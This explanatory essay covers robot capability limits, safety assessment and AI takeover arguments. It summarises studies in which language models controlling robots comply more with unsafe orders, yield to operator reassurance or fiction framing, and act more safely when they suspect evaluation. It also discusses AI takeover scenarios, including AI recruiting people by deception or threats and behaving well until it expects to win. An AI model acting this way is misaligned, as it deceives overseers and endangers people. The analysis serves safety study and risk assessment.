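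Units seldom publish why a robot didn't arrive, so it is also unclear how many robots fail because of their links. If lost links caused half of the failures on the way to Pokrovsk, robots that needed no link would arrive two-thirds of the time instead of one-third, but if lost links caused only a tenth, they would arrive 40% of the time.

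## Can a safety assessment rely on a robot's physical limits?

Safety assessments often rely on a claim that a robot can't do something, such as leave a building, work through the night or get past a gate. How long the claim stays true depends on what causes the limit. A software update won't get a wheeled robot through deep mud, but it may get the robot through tall grass that used to stop it.

### Physics, parts and software

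Some limits follow from physics, some from the parts now on sale, and some from the software that happens to be running.

| | Physics | Parts now on sale | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Climbing 100 m takes at least 981 joules per kilogram of robot | Battery packs store about 200 Wh/kg | A newly trained gait more than halved the motor power of the humanoid BRUCE |
| Sensing | Dense fog scatters nearly all of a laser pulse | A 16-beam lidar can miss a kerb more than 3.4 m away | Training on foggy images recovered nine-tenths of a camera system's losses in fog |
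| Navigation | Tyres can't push harder than friction allows | A robot without an arm can't open a gate | GPT-5's advice raised one robot's unaided share of a tall-grass section from 12% to 100% |

Physical limits are permanent, but they are often too loose to be useful for a safety assessment. A one-kilowatt-hour battery holds enough energy to lift a 35 kg robot more than 10 km, higher than Everest. In practice, the robot could climb only a small part of that height because its motors, gait and electronics waste energy, but engineers can reduce those losses.

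A limit set by a part lasts only until someone fits a better one. A much better battery may take decades to develop, since the energy stored per kilogram has doubled only about every twenty years. But fitting a better lidar may take just an afternoon, and with 64 beams over the same 30 degrees, at least one beam would be certain to hit the kerb from about 14 m away.

An update can remove a software limit overnight from every robot of the same model. Software limits are also easy to mistake for hardware limits. Benjie Holson expected robots to need force sensing to use a key, until Physical Intelligence's robots did it with cameras instead. Teleoperation is a useful check, but it shows only the minimum the hardware can do. Better software might succeed where a skilled operator fails, because trained software already controls a robot's balance far better than anyone could with a joystick.

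### The same robot with a newer model

In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a robot's performance depends on the model controlling it. They had general-purpose language models control simulated robot arms in 42 tasks. At each step, the model received camera images and chose where the grippers should go next, and fixed software turned that choice into joint movements. Using the same arms and interface, GPT-5.5 completed 0.88% of its trials and GPT-6 Astra completed 22.48%. Astra's average was higher than that of any of the 40 purpose-built robot models on the public leaderboard.

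Astra still did badly at precise work and failed all 50 attempts to insert tubes into a rack. But a purpose-built model succeeded at that task 59% of the time, so the simulated arms could do it. An assessor who had tested only Astra might have concluded that they couldn't.

Language models controlling real robot arms show a similar trend. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on six tasks, such as stacking bowls and capping a pen, with at most 40 actions per attempt. Between July and October 2026, the best score doubled about every 54 days. The strongest models scored 45 to 48%, mostly for partial progress rather than finished tasks. The trend can't continue for long on this test, because a score of 48% can double only once more.

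In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) at Anthropic repeated a 2025 experiment in which teams of employees who weren't roboticists programmed an off-the-shelf robot dog to do a set of tasks. This time Claude Opus 4.7 worked almost entirely alone. It finished four tasks in under ten minutes, compared with 181 minutes for the fastest team, which had used an older Claude model (AI Beat, *Project Fetch Phase Two*, 2026). Some of the gain must come from removing the people, who type and discuss slowly. That hardly matters for a safety assessment, because the tasks took a nineteenth of the time with the same robot dog.

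### What does passing a test course establish?

The American standards agency NIST and the standards body ASTM designed the best-developed tests of a robot's physical abilities, for robots that help bomb technicians and rescue crews. NIST's *Performance of Emergency Response Robots* lists courses of gravel, sand and tilted ramps. It also lists gaps, hurdles and stairs, which testers make harder step by step until they find the most the robot can handle. Other tests measure endurance on rough terrain, the smallest detail the operator can see through the camera, and radio range with and without a clear line of sight. NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2022) also includes a draft test for delays in the video and control signals.

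In the sustained speed test in NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2021), a robot drives laps around two obstacles while straddling a line on the floor, in bright light or near darkness. A lap counts as a fault if anyone touches the robot or gives its operator a hint. To demonstrate 80% reliability with 80% confidence, the robot must complete ten laps with no faults, 20 with at most one, or 30 with at most three. This rule is conservative, because a robot that completes 80% of its laps without a fault has only an 11% chance of completing ten in a row without one (0.8¹⁰).

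These tests serve buyers, who want to know what a robot will do reliably. NIST lets each fire brigade or police force decide what level it needs. Someone assessing danger needs to know what the robot might manage even once. A robot that climbs a staircase on one attempt in five would fail the test badly, but over ten attempts it has an 89% chance of reaching the top at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰), as long as the falls don't break it. So although a pass is good evidence that a robot can do something, a fail is only weak evidence that it can't.

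A test result also applies only to the combination of robot, settings and operator that was tested, all of which NIST's score sheet records. After a software update, the old score describes only the earlier version of the robot.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Engineers can usually treat a robot arm bolted to the floor as safe when its brakes are on and its power is off. But a two-legged robot may topple in that state, as the engineering association IEEE (2025) points out in its study of humanoid standards. If a humanoid 1.7 m tall fell like a rigid pole, its head would hit the ground at √(3gL), or about 7 m/s (25 km/h). The larger models now weigh nearly 90 kg. Makers said in July 2026 that they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid, according to Humanoid Guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier*.

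A flat battery or an emergency stop can itself be a hazard. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that cutting the power to a walking humanoid may do more harm than whatever prompted the stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, Agility's Digit keeps its motors powered until it has come to a gentle halt. But a controlled halt needs working sensors, motors and balance software, so it may fail if a fault in one of them caused the emergency. A wide wheeled base avoids much of this problem, which is a good reason to prefer one wherever the floor allows it.

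ISO is still drafting a safety standard, 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports a target publication date of around May 2028. Until then, each manufacturer has to make its own case that its robot is safe. IEEE found in 2025 that there was no standard way to test whether a robot's balance protections work. Engineers normally rate a safety device by its dangerous failures per hour, but a humanoid can fall even when every part is working, because of what it is doing and where.

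Even the finished standard will leave a lot out. The draft covers only workplaces that keep the public out, and it excludes robots that an operator drives. Meeting the standard would be evidence that a robot is acceptably safe in its intended place, but little evidence of what it could do elsewhere.

### A warehouse humanoid behind a fence

Suppose a warehouse humanoid stays inside a fence and runs for 90 minutes on a charge, enough to walk at most 5.4 km at 1 m/s. These limits reduce only the risk that it goes somewhere else or keeps doing something harmful for a long time. They aren't enough to judge the robot low-risk, because it could still fall on a worker standing next to it in about a second.

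If the robot can recharge itself, its 90-minute battery life limits only how far it can get from electricity. A robot that carried its charger and could use ordinary sockets might walk for 90 minutes, charge for 30, and cover up to 65 km a day. The owner can restore part of the limit by using chargers that work only at one dock, with a switch that people can reach but the robot can't.

A fence may do very little to contain a robot that can open doors. Fences around robots are mainly meant to keep people out, and many have a latch that any hand can lift. A sensor that stops the robot when the gate opens is better protection, as long as its signal travels through a separate circuit that the robot's software can't switch off.

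Other machines can make up for what the humanoid lacks. A forklift could push the fence aside, a second robot could bring a charged battery, and a self-driving van could take the humanoid a hundred kilometres away. Each machine might pass if assessed alone, so the assessor has to look at the whole site and find out which vehicles, doors and lifts accept commands over the network, and from whom.

A stronger model could make all of these more likely at once, because opening a latch, finding a socket and coordinating with a forklift depend largely on software. The robot's test results would then be out of date. Repeating the tests need not take long. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) used the testing framework described in *Inspect Robots* to set up two small sets of tabletop tasks in under two days each, and then tested each further model in three to eight hours. Tests of a humanoid loose in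 a warehouse would take more work.

The robot's motor strength, weight and need for electricity stay the same whichever model controls it, but the rest of the assessment depends on conditions that people have to maintain. The robot is low-risk as long as people can cut the power to its dock, the gate has its own stop circuit, no other machine acts on the robot's commands, and nobody has changed its model since the last test. These conditions cover only what this robot might do, and an AI system could do harm through people or computer networks without using a robot.

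### Limits that people impose

Many of the limits that keep robots safe today are deliberate. Axios' *Why robots need fences* reported in May 2025 that makers were testing humanoids inside cages and that robotaxis kept to chosen neighbourhoods. A geofence is a boundary that exists only in software, and it works only if the robot can locate itself accurately. If the robot's position estimate is off by 10 m, it can travel 10 m past the line while its software still places it inside. Engineers should therefore set the geofence inside the intended limit by at least the largest position error they expect.

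Speed caps work because the energy of a collision rises with the square of the speed. A 90 kg robot carries about 100 joules of kinetic energy at 1.5 m/s and about 25 joules at half that speed. Software can also check each movement before the robot makes it. In tests on real arms, Leet and colleagues used one guard to keep commands within the hardware's limits and another to cap how far an arm could move in one action. The precaution was reasonable because Zhang and colleagues had stopped their own trials on real arms after 33 attempts, when Astra repeatedly ordered movements that damaged the equipment.

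However, caps make robots less useful. Many industrial robots stop when a person comes close, but humanoids are meant to touch things, as Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* notes. A speed cap also can't prevent harm that doesn't depend on speed, such as a robot pouring bleach into acid.

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed limiting where, for how long and at what scale autonomous weapons may operate. It would ban those that are unpredictable or target people, and confine the rest to places without civilians, under human supervision. The limits on area and time help a commander foresee what the weapon will encounter. If two civilian vehicles an hour pass through each square kilometre, a weapon active over 1 km² for half an hour will encounter an average of one vehicle, while a weapon active over 10 km² for five hours will encounter an average of 100.

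Short battery life can't replace such a rule, because the next model may fly longer and a weapon that sits and waits uses hardly any power. But a flat battery stops any drone, including one used by an army that hasn't accepted the rule and so isn't bound by it.

### Do language models refuse unsafe orders when they have a body?

A robot that refused every harmful order would need fewer physical barriers around it. Developers train language models to refuse such orders in conversation, and several research teams have tested whether the same models still refuse when they control robots.

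In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models five unsafe instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests when a user asked for instructions in text, but only 18 to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot. When six of the models steered the grippers of a real robot, they refused in 18% of 612 trials. Often the model hadn't recognized the object, but that can't fully explain the lower refusal rates, because models given a list of the objects still refused far less often as controllers than in text.

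*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) studied orders that are harmless in themselves but unsafe because of something in the room. For example, a colleague asks the robot to put some items away in a reagent fridge, and one of the items is a *Salmonella* culture. Across six models and eleven tasks, the share of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% when the model controlled a simulated arm. In 73% of the unsafe cases, the model pointed out the hazard and then went ahead anyway. When a model refused, a simple reassurance from the operator often got it to comply.

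The two studies disagree about the leading commercial models. In Alt's tests, the whole increase came from three models with downloadable weights, while two GPT models and a Claude model were about as safe with a robot arm as in chat. Sun and colleagues found that every model refused less often when it controlled the robot, including GPT-6 Astra, which both studies tested. The tasks, prompts and controls all differed, so it is hard to tell why the studies disagree. One study used only five tasks and the other eleven, so the exact percentages are weak evidence.

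Older and weaker models also comply with many harmful instructions. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 language models as controllers of a simulated medical robot and found that they complied with 54% of harmful instructions on average.

Refusal is also an incomplete measure of safety. The two GPT models in Alt's study rarely did anything dangerous, but they left 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks undone when they controlled the arm. They usually declined a dangerous job even when the scene offered a safe way to do it. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) argues that a score for accepting or refusing is too crude, and also tests whether a robot should recover by itself or hand over to a person.

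The three downloadable models in Alt's study acted unsafely less often when they wrote that they might be under evaluation. If other models do the same, simulated tests will make robots look safer than they are.

### Is it enough to train the model better?

*AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) argues that safety should not depend on the AI being right. Barez and colleagues got robots to accept dangerous orders by presenting the orders as fiction, without touching the hardware. Barez wants zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, and a physical emergency brake. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) describes a broader plan from the same group, with written rules for the model, safety checks at several stages of the system, and training data about safety.

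The weakness may come from gaps in training, which developers can fill, so the failure of so many models now doesn't show that training can't work. The commercial models' results in Alt's study support this explanation, and Alt suggests that modest amounts of safety training on robot tasks might help the others.

Another reply is that outside safeguards also have limitations. A zone that no arm can enter would stop a robot from hitting a patient, but also from helping the patient sit up. A brake may need software to be safe, as the falling humanoid shows. A guard that checks only position and force can't distinguish bleach from water. Alt proposes a monitor that compares each pour or placement with the laboratory's records, which would catch the *Salmonella* culture but not a hazard that nobody had recorded.

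The case for outside safeguards still holds despite these replies, because such safeguards fail for different reasons than the model does. A second copy of the model would be a poor safeguard because the two copies would tend to miss the same cases, as two sensors that both rely on light would.

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a laboratory for this kind of research, point out that industry has introduced harmful machines before, and that regulation caught up only after many workers were hurt. They therefore disagree with people who expect the market to solve the problem because customers won't buy dangerous robots. They also say robots are harder to recall than chatbots. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers in minutes, but if the model runs on board thousands of robots in homes and hospitals, someone may have to go to each one. Keeping every robot permanently online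 would make the recall faster, but it would also give an intruder a way to reach the whole fleet.

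## Would the limits of robots defeat a machine uprising?

If an intruder or a hostile AI system did gain control of every robot in the world at once, the robots might not get far. Randall Munroe, who draws the web comic xkcd and once worked on robots at NASA, imagined such an uprising in a 2012 comic thought experiment, *Robot Apocalypse*. He predicted that it would end quickly because the robots would all break down or get stuck against walls.

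### Munroe's uprising

Munroe supposes that every existing machine suddenly starts attacking people, blindly and with only the sensors and motors it already has. Laboratory robots charge at the door, and most fall over. The few that get through struggle with the rubber strip on the threshold, and hours later most of them are in nearby bathrooms, attacking paper towel dispensers they have mistaken for people. Factory robots are stronger but bolted to the floor, so people can avoid them by staying out of reach. Military drones are dangerous, but they soon run out of fuel and missiles, and many never get out of their hangars.

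Cars do more damage, although most are parked and have no way to find people to hit. Munroe estimates that roughly ten million are on US roads at any moment. Americans drive 3 trillion miles a year, which takes 100 billion hours at an average speed of 30 mph. The occupants of moving cars would be in danger, but they could pull the parking brake, and they could steer because the steering wheel had a direct mechanical link to the wheels.

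Munroe makes an exception for nuclear weapons. They are the most dangerous part of the thought experiment, and the danger doesn't depend on robots. People have to launch the weapons, but they rely on computers for information, and hostile computers could give them false orders, which some would follow and others would ignore. Machines whose goal was to rule afterwards would have a reason to hold back, because nuclear explosions produce electromagnetic pulses that destroy circuits, and computers tend to be in the same places as people.

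### The same machines in 2026

Robots have since overcome some of the obstacles Munroe described. Good legged robots can climb stairs, so a rubber threshold would stop few of them. Software that steers a robot around a mannequin on a path can probably tell a person from a towel dispenser. But closed doors still stop many robots, and factory arms are still bolted down.

Cars have changed more. Robotaxis drive themselves through cities, so a hostile one would not have to accelerate blindly. But there are still few of them. Waymo recalled 3,791 after the flood in San Antonio, about one for every 2,600 of Munroe's ten million cars. Many newer private cars can also steer and brake by computer, but most of them couldn't cross a city alone.

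Humanoid robots can now run a half-marathon, but many break down on the way, and most need a charge or a fresh battery within a few hours. Small drones have become far more dangerous than anything in Munroe's account, as the war in Ukraine shows, but people launch and steer nearly all of them. Without people to recharge them, most would run out of power after about an hour of flight.

Under Munroe's rules, people would probably still win in late 2026, though with greater losses. But his machines are hostile without having a plan, which leaves out what matters most, because people who worry about an AI takeover worry mainly about AI that plans well. A capable AI system with poor robots would have little reason to start a fight it expected to lose.

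### The serious version of the argument

The serious argument has three premises:

1. To take over, AI systems would need physical force or physical labour.
2. They could get these only from capable mobile robots.
3. Robots will stay about as limited as they are now for the period in question.

If all three premises are true, an AI takeover is not a near-term danger. The argument is valid, so anyone who disputes its conclusion has to show that at least one premise is false.

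The argument holds even if robots are more capable than Munroe's. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, points out that controlling the world takes more than intelligence. It also takes workers, infrastructure and natural resources, and a rogue AI would start with none of these three. Few if any robots can repair overhead power lines or replace failing servers, so an AI system that turned on people would be attacking the workers who maintain it. It would still depend on those workers even if robots could win races and some battles.

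A commenter on Lee's article argues that Europeans overpowered the peoples of the Americas because they brought guns and diseases, not because they were more intelligent. Without modern tools, the commenter adds, they would have needed decades to make guns from scratch. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence alone is enough. However, an AI system would start in a world full of factories, vehicles and weapons, many of which already run on software.

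*Why They Disagree* (2025), a map of opinions about AI risk, records one speaker's sceptical argument that a runaway AI would need more energy and material than the Earth can supply. That limit may rule out some extreme scenarios, but taking control of the existing economy wouldn't require more energy than the economy already uses.

### Control takes less force than extinction

Ruling people has always required physical work and some threat of force, so the first premise is true in a broad sense. But rulers rarely do the work or the fighting themselves. The amount of force they need also depends on their aim, and a takeover could leave almost everyone alive. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that only some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction.

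*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, gives the example of the Netherlands in 1940. The German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or one in every 7,800 of the country's nine million inhabitants, and the Netherlands surrendered.

The example is useful, but it understates the force involved. German troops were already fighting in the Netherlands, and thousands of soldiers had been killed or wounded before the bombing. The Dutch gave in to an army that clearly could carry out its threats. An AI system would need an equally believable threat, although people could supply the force behind it, as they did for Germany.

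Appel's *Bugs In The Robot Revolution*, an early reply to Munroe, quotes a reader who agrees that robots could do little damage but argues that computers could do great harm without an army, because farming, electricity, fuel and money all depend on machines. If those machines stopped working, people would soon be fighting each other for food. Such a collapse would be a catastrophe but not a takeover, and it could easily shut down the AI system that caused it, since data centres also need electricity and spare parts.

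### Could people serve as the hands?

The best-known argument that AI systems would not need robots to get force and labour is Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assumes AI that is no more intelligent than people and has no body, but can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. He argues that these systems would be dangerous because there would be so many of them.

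Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first such model could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and use it to rent computers to run more copies.

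The estimate depends heavily on the ratio of training to running costs. If training takes T operations and each copy uses r operations per second, the same computing can run

N = T/(r × 31.5 million)

copies for a year, since a year has about 31.5 million seconds. With T = 10³⁰ and r = 10¹⁴, N is about 317 million, which fits Karnofsky's figure. With T = 10²⁶ and the same r, it is only about 32,000, fewer people than many large companies employ. More efficient software would raise the number again, and so would buying more computers.

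Such a workforce could get physical things done through people. Karnofsky expects AI systems could recruit human allies by paying, deceiving or threatening them, or by sincerely promising to treat them well later. Companies and governments might also put AI in charge of robots and weapons without being tricked, because it was profitable or useful. Karnofsky compares this to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilization over the internet. We should worry about them even though they couldn't touch anything on Earth.

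The comparison assumes that the copies all work together against people, a premise Karnofsky states explicitly. If some reported the others, their numbers would matter much less.

Waymo already pays tow-truck operators to shut its cars' doors, so a machine without hands can still get a physical job done if someone will do it for money. This example doesn't show that people would help with an attack, because shutting a car door is harmless and the customer is a well-known company.

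### What can money not buy?

In the discussion below the *Understanding AI* article, Lee replied to Karnofsky that an AI system would struggle to build an army in secret, even with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million online workers. Money would not be the difficulty, since a trillion dollars would pay 20 million people $50,000 each for a year. But a large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and learn what the factory was for. The workers would work out what they were building, and some of them would tell the government. A remote island would need ports and airports first, and governments would notice the deliveries. Small hidden workshops might produce small arms, but not the heavy equipment for a global war.

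A calculation supports Lee on secrecy. If each of n people who know about a project has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that nobody does is 0.99ⁿ. That is 90% for ten people, 37% for 100, and about 0.004% for 1,000. Bribes and threats might lower the 1%, but anyone who turns down a bribe could report the offer.

Workers can report only what they understand, though. Most of the more than 100,000 people who worked on the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War did not know what they were making. But a government enforced the secrecy and dealt with awkward questions, and a rogue AI would lack that support unless a government was already helping it.

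Lee's reply is convincing about an AI system that secretly builds an army from nothing, but less so about one that people have already put in charge of ordinary businesses, where there may be nothing to report. Another reader observes that warehouse staff already pack whatever the computer tells them to, and that millions of drivers follow directions from a map service. Lee finds it hard to see how anyone could get from there to controlling the world, and nobody in the discussion describes a complete path. But Lee accepts that people who put AI in charge of everything will be in trouble if it turns against them.

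Human helpers can refuse, as sceptics say, but only if they know what they are refusing and can bear the consequences. A person who receives an openly violent request can go to the police, but an accountant has no obvious reason to do so when software that has been right for years advises approving an ordinary-looking payment.

### How long will robots stay this limited?

The third premise is harder to defend now than it was in 2012. Humanoids run far faster than they did in 2025, and the newest language models control robot arms far better than slightly older models did with the same arms. But batteries improve much more slowly, and robots in the field still need people to rescue and repair them.

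Hardware progress also affects skills that sceptics have regarded as far off. Rodney Brooks argued in 2025 that robots lacked the sense of touch they would need for human-level dexterity. Meta has since published details of Tactus, a touch-sensing system built into fabric. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described it in a newsletter as the hands a superintelligence would need to take over the world. Better touch sensing alone wouldn't make a robot reliable, but Tactus suggests that forecasters shouldn't treat the lack of touch as permanent.

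The number of robots matters too, because a software improvement could apply to machines that people have already bought. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), published by the American research organization RAND, warns that millions of robots may one day be a single software update away from serving a hostile AI. The harm an update could do depends on the robot's body, and the paper points out that a hacked robot vacuum cleaner is much less dangerous than a hacked humanoid. It therefore recommends specialized robots with no more strength, speed or computing power than their job requires. It also suggests allowing updates only through a cable at an authorized charging station.

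These measures would make the third premise true by design, at least for some robots. But they have an economic cost, and Vermeer and colleagues admit that there are few, if any, ways to restrict capable robots without one. For example, a company that wants one humanoid to do ten jobs needs the general ability that these measures would limit.

Even if robots stay weak for another decade, AI systems might wait. In one of Karnofsky's scenarios, the systems mostly behave well while people give them more work and more machines, and they act together only once they expect to win. Weak robots would then delay a takeover rather than prevent it. Waiting would be risky for the AI systems, because developers regularly replace their models, and a newer model might have different aims or expose the older one. A delay would also give people time to improve their safeguards, so it is valuable even if robots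 eventually become good enough for a takeover.

### Would people notice in time?

Sceptics also argue that physical action is slow. Suppose that assembling a large force takes ten years, half of it planning and half construction. If AI did the planning 100 times faster but construction took as long as before, the project would still take just over five years. If planning took nine of the ten years and construction only one, the same speedup would cut the total to about 13 months. Faster planning therefore helps much less when most of the work is physical, and long construction projects are easier to spot.

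The supply chains that robots depend on are also fragile. A factory can stop for want of one part, and fighting tends to close roads and ports and cut power lines that the attacker needs too. In Ukraine, even a single ground robot depends on drivers, mechanics and a supply of batteries. This is a strong reason to doubt that a force could succeed if it had to build and supply itself while people were attacking it. It is a much weaker reason if the factories and ports keep working because nobody realizes there is a conflict.

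Noticing an attack may not be enough to stop it, either. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four 2025 RAND exercises in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers. They first learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible.

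In every exercise, participants wanted to shut down the affected machines but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which machines were most at risk, and they would have needed the cooperation of many companies, some of them foreign. They also struggled to choose a response before they knew who was to blame. If China had attacked, they would want to prepare for war, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help to contain it.

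The exercises are not evidence that AI could carry out such an attack, because the researchers wrote the attack into the scenario. Analysts filled 33 of the 50 places, and current or former officials filled only 17. But the exercises did find real gaps in preparation, which weaken the argument that people would stop an uprising simply because they could see it.

Some fleets would be easier to stop than the participants feared. Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan stopped by themselves when they apparently lost contact with the company. Cutting the link would stop any robot programmed to halt when it loses contact, unless the attacker had already changed that rule. A robot with a capable AI model on board might keep operating without the link.

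### How RAND counted physical difficulty

Michael Vermeer, lead author of the warning about software updates, had earlier led a more sceptical study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that his team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The team asked only whether AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

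It examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate warming of the climate. Nuclear war would be catastrophic but would probably leave survivors, because people are so numerous and widely spread. The team couldn't rule out extinction through disease, although an attacker would somehow have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Deliberate warming with industrial gases could in principle make the Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this a potential falsification of the hypothesis, while adding that AI's role was unclear.

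Vermeer describes every route to extinction as immensely challenging. To succeed, an AI system would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people

The study thus treats physical difficulty as a set of conditions that an AI system would have to meet, rather than as a probability. This is sensible because nobody has the data to calculate a probability, and an assessor can check each condition as technology changes.

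For the disease scenario, The Sociable reports that the AI would need either human assistance or generally capable robots. The word "or" matters a great deal. If people would help with probability h and robots would be good enough with probability r, independently of each other, the chance of having at least one of them is

1 − (1 − h)(1 − r)

Suppose, for illustration, that h is 50% and r is 5%. The chance is then 52.5%. If robots were useless, it would still be 50%, so weak robots give little protection while human help is available.

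These limits give much more protection against extinction. An AI system that was killing everyone would lose its helpers, so h would fall towards zero and the result would depend almost entirely on r. The system would also have to run its own power stations and repair its own computers. Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR thinks AI will soon be able to do this, while Lee thinks it may never be able to (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*).

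The Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND's test was too strict, because an AI system that had gained control could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed. This is right about takeover, but RAND wasn't assessing takeover. The Observatory also objects that RAND considered only three methods when a superintelligent AI might find others. RAND was looking for a counterexample to its own hypothesis, so one workable method would have been enough. But considering only three would be a serious flaw in a proof that AI is safe, so the objection does apply to anyone who cites the study as proof that extinction is nearly impossible.

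### A robot war or a gradual takeover

The sceptical argument still gives good reason to doubt that a sudden robot war would succeed. To win one in the next few years, AI systems would need machines that could fight, recharge and repair one another while people cut their power and blocked the roads. Today's robots can do little of this without a human crew. A software update could make them more skilful overnight, but it couldn't supply the chargers, spare parts and mechanics they would need.

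The argument is much weaker against control that AI gains through institutions and people. An AI system might come to run companies, manage money, draft laws and advise generals, and people would carry out its decisions as part of their jobs, so it would not need robots. One contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* draws a similar distinction between a sudden "rogue AI" event and gradual disempowerment, and thinks either could lead to human extinction. That is a personal judgement, and the gradual version has its own obstacles. Courts, voters, shareholders and rival AI systems could all interfere, and staff could stop following the advice. These obstacles are political and hardly depend on the physical limits of robots.

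Lee's remedy is to deny AI control of weapons and other key infrastructure. One reader objects that this would sacrifice much of the economic benefit of AI, and Lee admits that people may lack the foresight and discipline to do it.

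## Could AI systems keep themselves running without people?

An AI system that ruled through people would still depend on them to repair its power lines and make its chips. In January 2026, Cotra defined a milestone at which that dependence would end, a "self-sufficient AI population". This population consists of AI systems and the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, and it is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

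Whether AI systems meet the definition depends on what people have built as well as how capable the AI is. AI systems might know how to run a power station, but if people had been doing all the repairs there, the systems might not get enough robots into place before the electricity failed.

### The work that people do now

Just to keep running, the AI systems would need robots to repair and eventually replace the power grid, the buildings and the chips. To grow, they would also have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power plants. In the longer term, Cotra adds, they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves against dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

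An AI that killed everyone before it could keep itself running without people would also end its own existence. If one in ten of the remaining servers failed each year and none were replaced, about a third would still work after ten years. The electricity would probably fail much sooner, because gas and coal plants need constant deliveries of fuel. This dependence gives an AI that wants to survive a strong reason to wait, but it doesn't protect people from an AI that miscalculates or doesn't care whether it survives.

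AI systems would not need to be self-sufficient to take over if they left people alive. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while people still did key physical tasks for them. The systems could also use that control to make people build whatever the systems lacked.

Alexey Turchin, who writes about extinction risks, has argued that robotic infrastructure is central to any scenario in which AI kills everyone and survives. In a world without vastly superhuman intelligence or microscopic self-copying machines, Turchin argues, an AI would first have to gain control of a country, probably through human figureheads, and then build an industry that ran without people. Only then could it attack and survive. The AI would be most exposed while building this industry, because other countries could notice and bomb it. Turchin guesses that this stage might take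 about a year.

The argument is sound as far as survival goes, but the AI might not need to hide the industry if companies and governments wanted the robots.

### Ten years or fifty?

In 2026, Cotra and Lee debated how soon AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years, and wrote in January that it might happen within five. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, with less than a 10% chance that it happens within twenty years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never does.

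Lee's main evidence is how slowly earlier robots spread. Six years before the debate, Lee saw Starship's delivery robots at George Mason University in Virginia and wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though they needed no major hardware breakthrough. Lee suspects that repairs, reliability and thin profits held them back. After someone builds a humanoid with all the abilities of a person, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

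Starship's delivery robots may be a poor guide to industries where robots would earn more. Delivering lunch isn't very profitable, while AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make. Cotra expects this demand to push companies to automate chip production. Lee agrees that more chip factories would be profitable, but doubts that replacing their workers would make the factories run much faster.

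They also disagree about whether the growth in humanoid production is useful for forecasting yet. Cotra asks whether, if production of capable robots were doubling every year, forecasters should simply extend the trend, as they can for solar panels. Lee accepts that costs fall predictably once mass production is under way, but doesn't think today's humanoids are good enough for their numbers to count as the start of such a trend.

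### Weak bodies or weak minds?

Cotra thinks the main reason today's humanoids aren't very useful is the software that controls them. Lee thinks the bodies also fall short, especially in their hands, their energy use and how often they need repair.

The evidence on software mostly supports Cotra. For example, GPT-6 Astra performed much better than GPT-5.5 with the same simulated arms. Industry executives and researchers expressed a similar view in a Reuters investigation, published by Khaleej Times as *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026). They said that Chinese makers produce excellent hardware but that the robots lack the intelligence for general work.

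But one detail in the investigation suggests that software isn't the whole problem. At a centre in the Chinese city of Liuzhou, people wearing headsets steer humanoids through simple tasks to produce training data. An experienced trainer might get one usable movement in 50 attempts, and a novice one in 300. People already control these robots, so weak AI can't explain the low yield. The cause could be the robots' bodies, the clumsy controls or a strict standard for what counts as usable.

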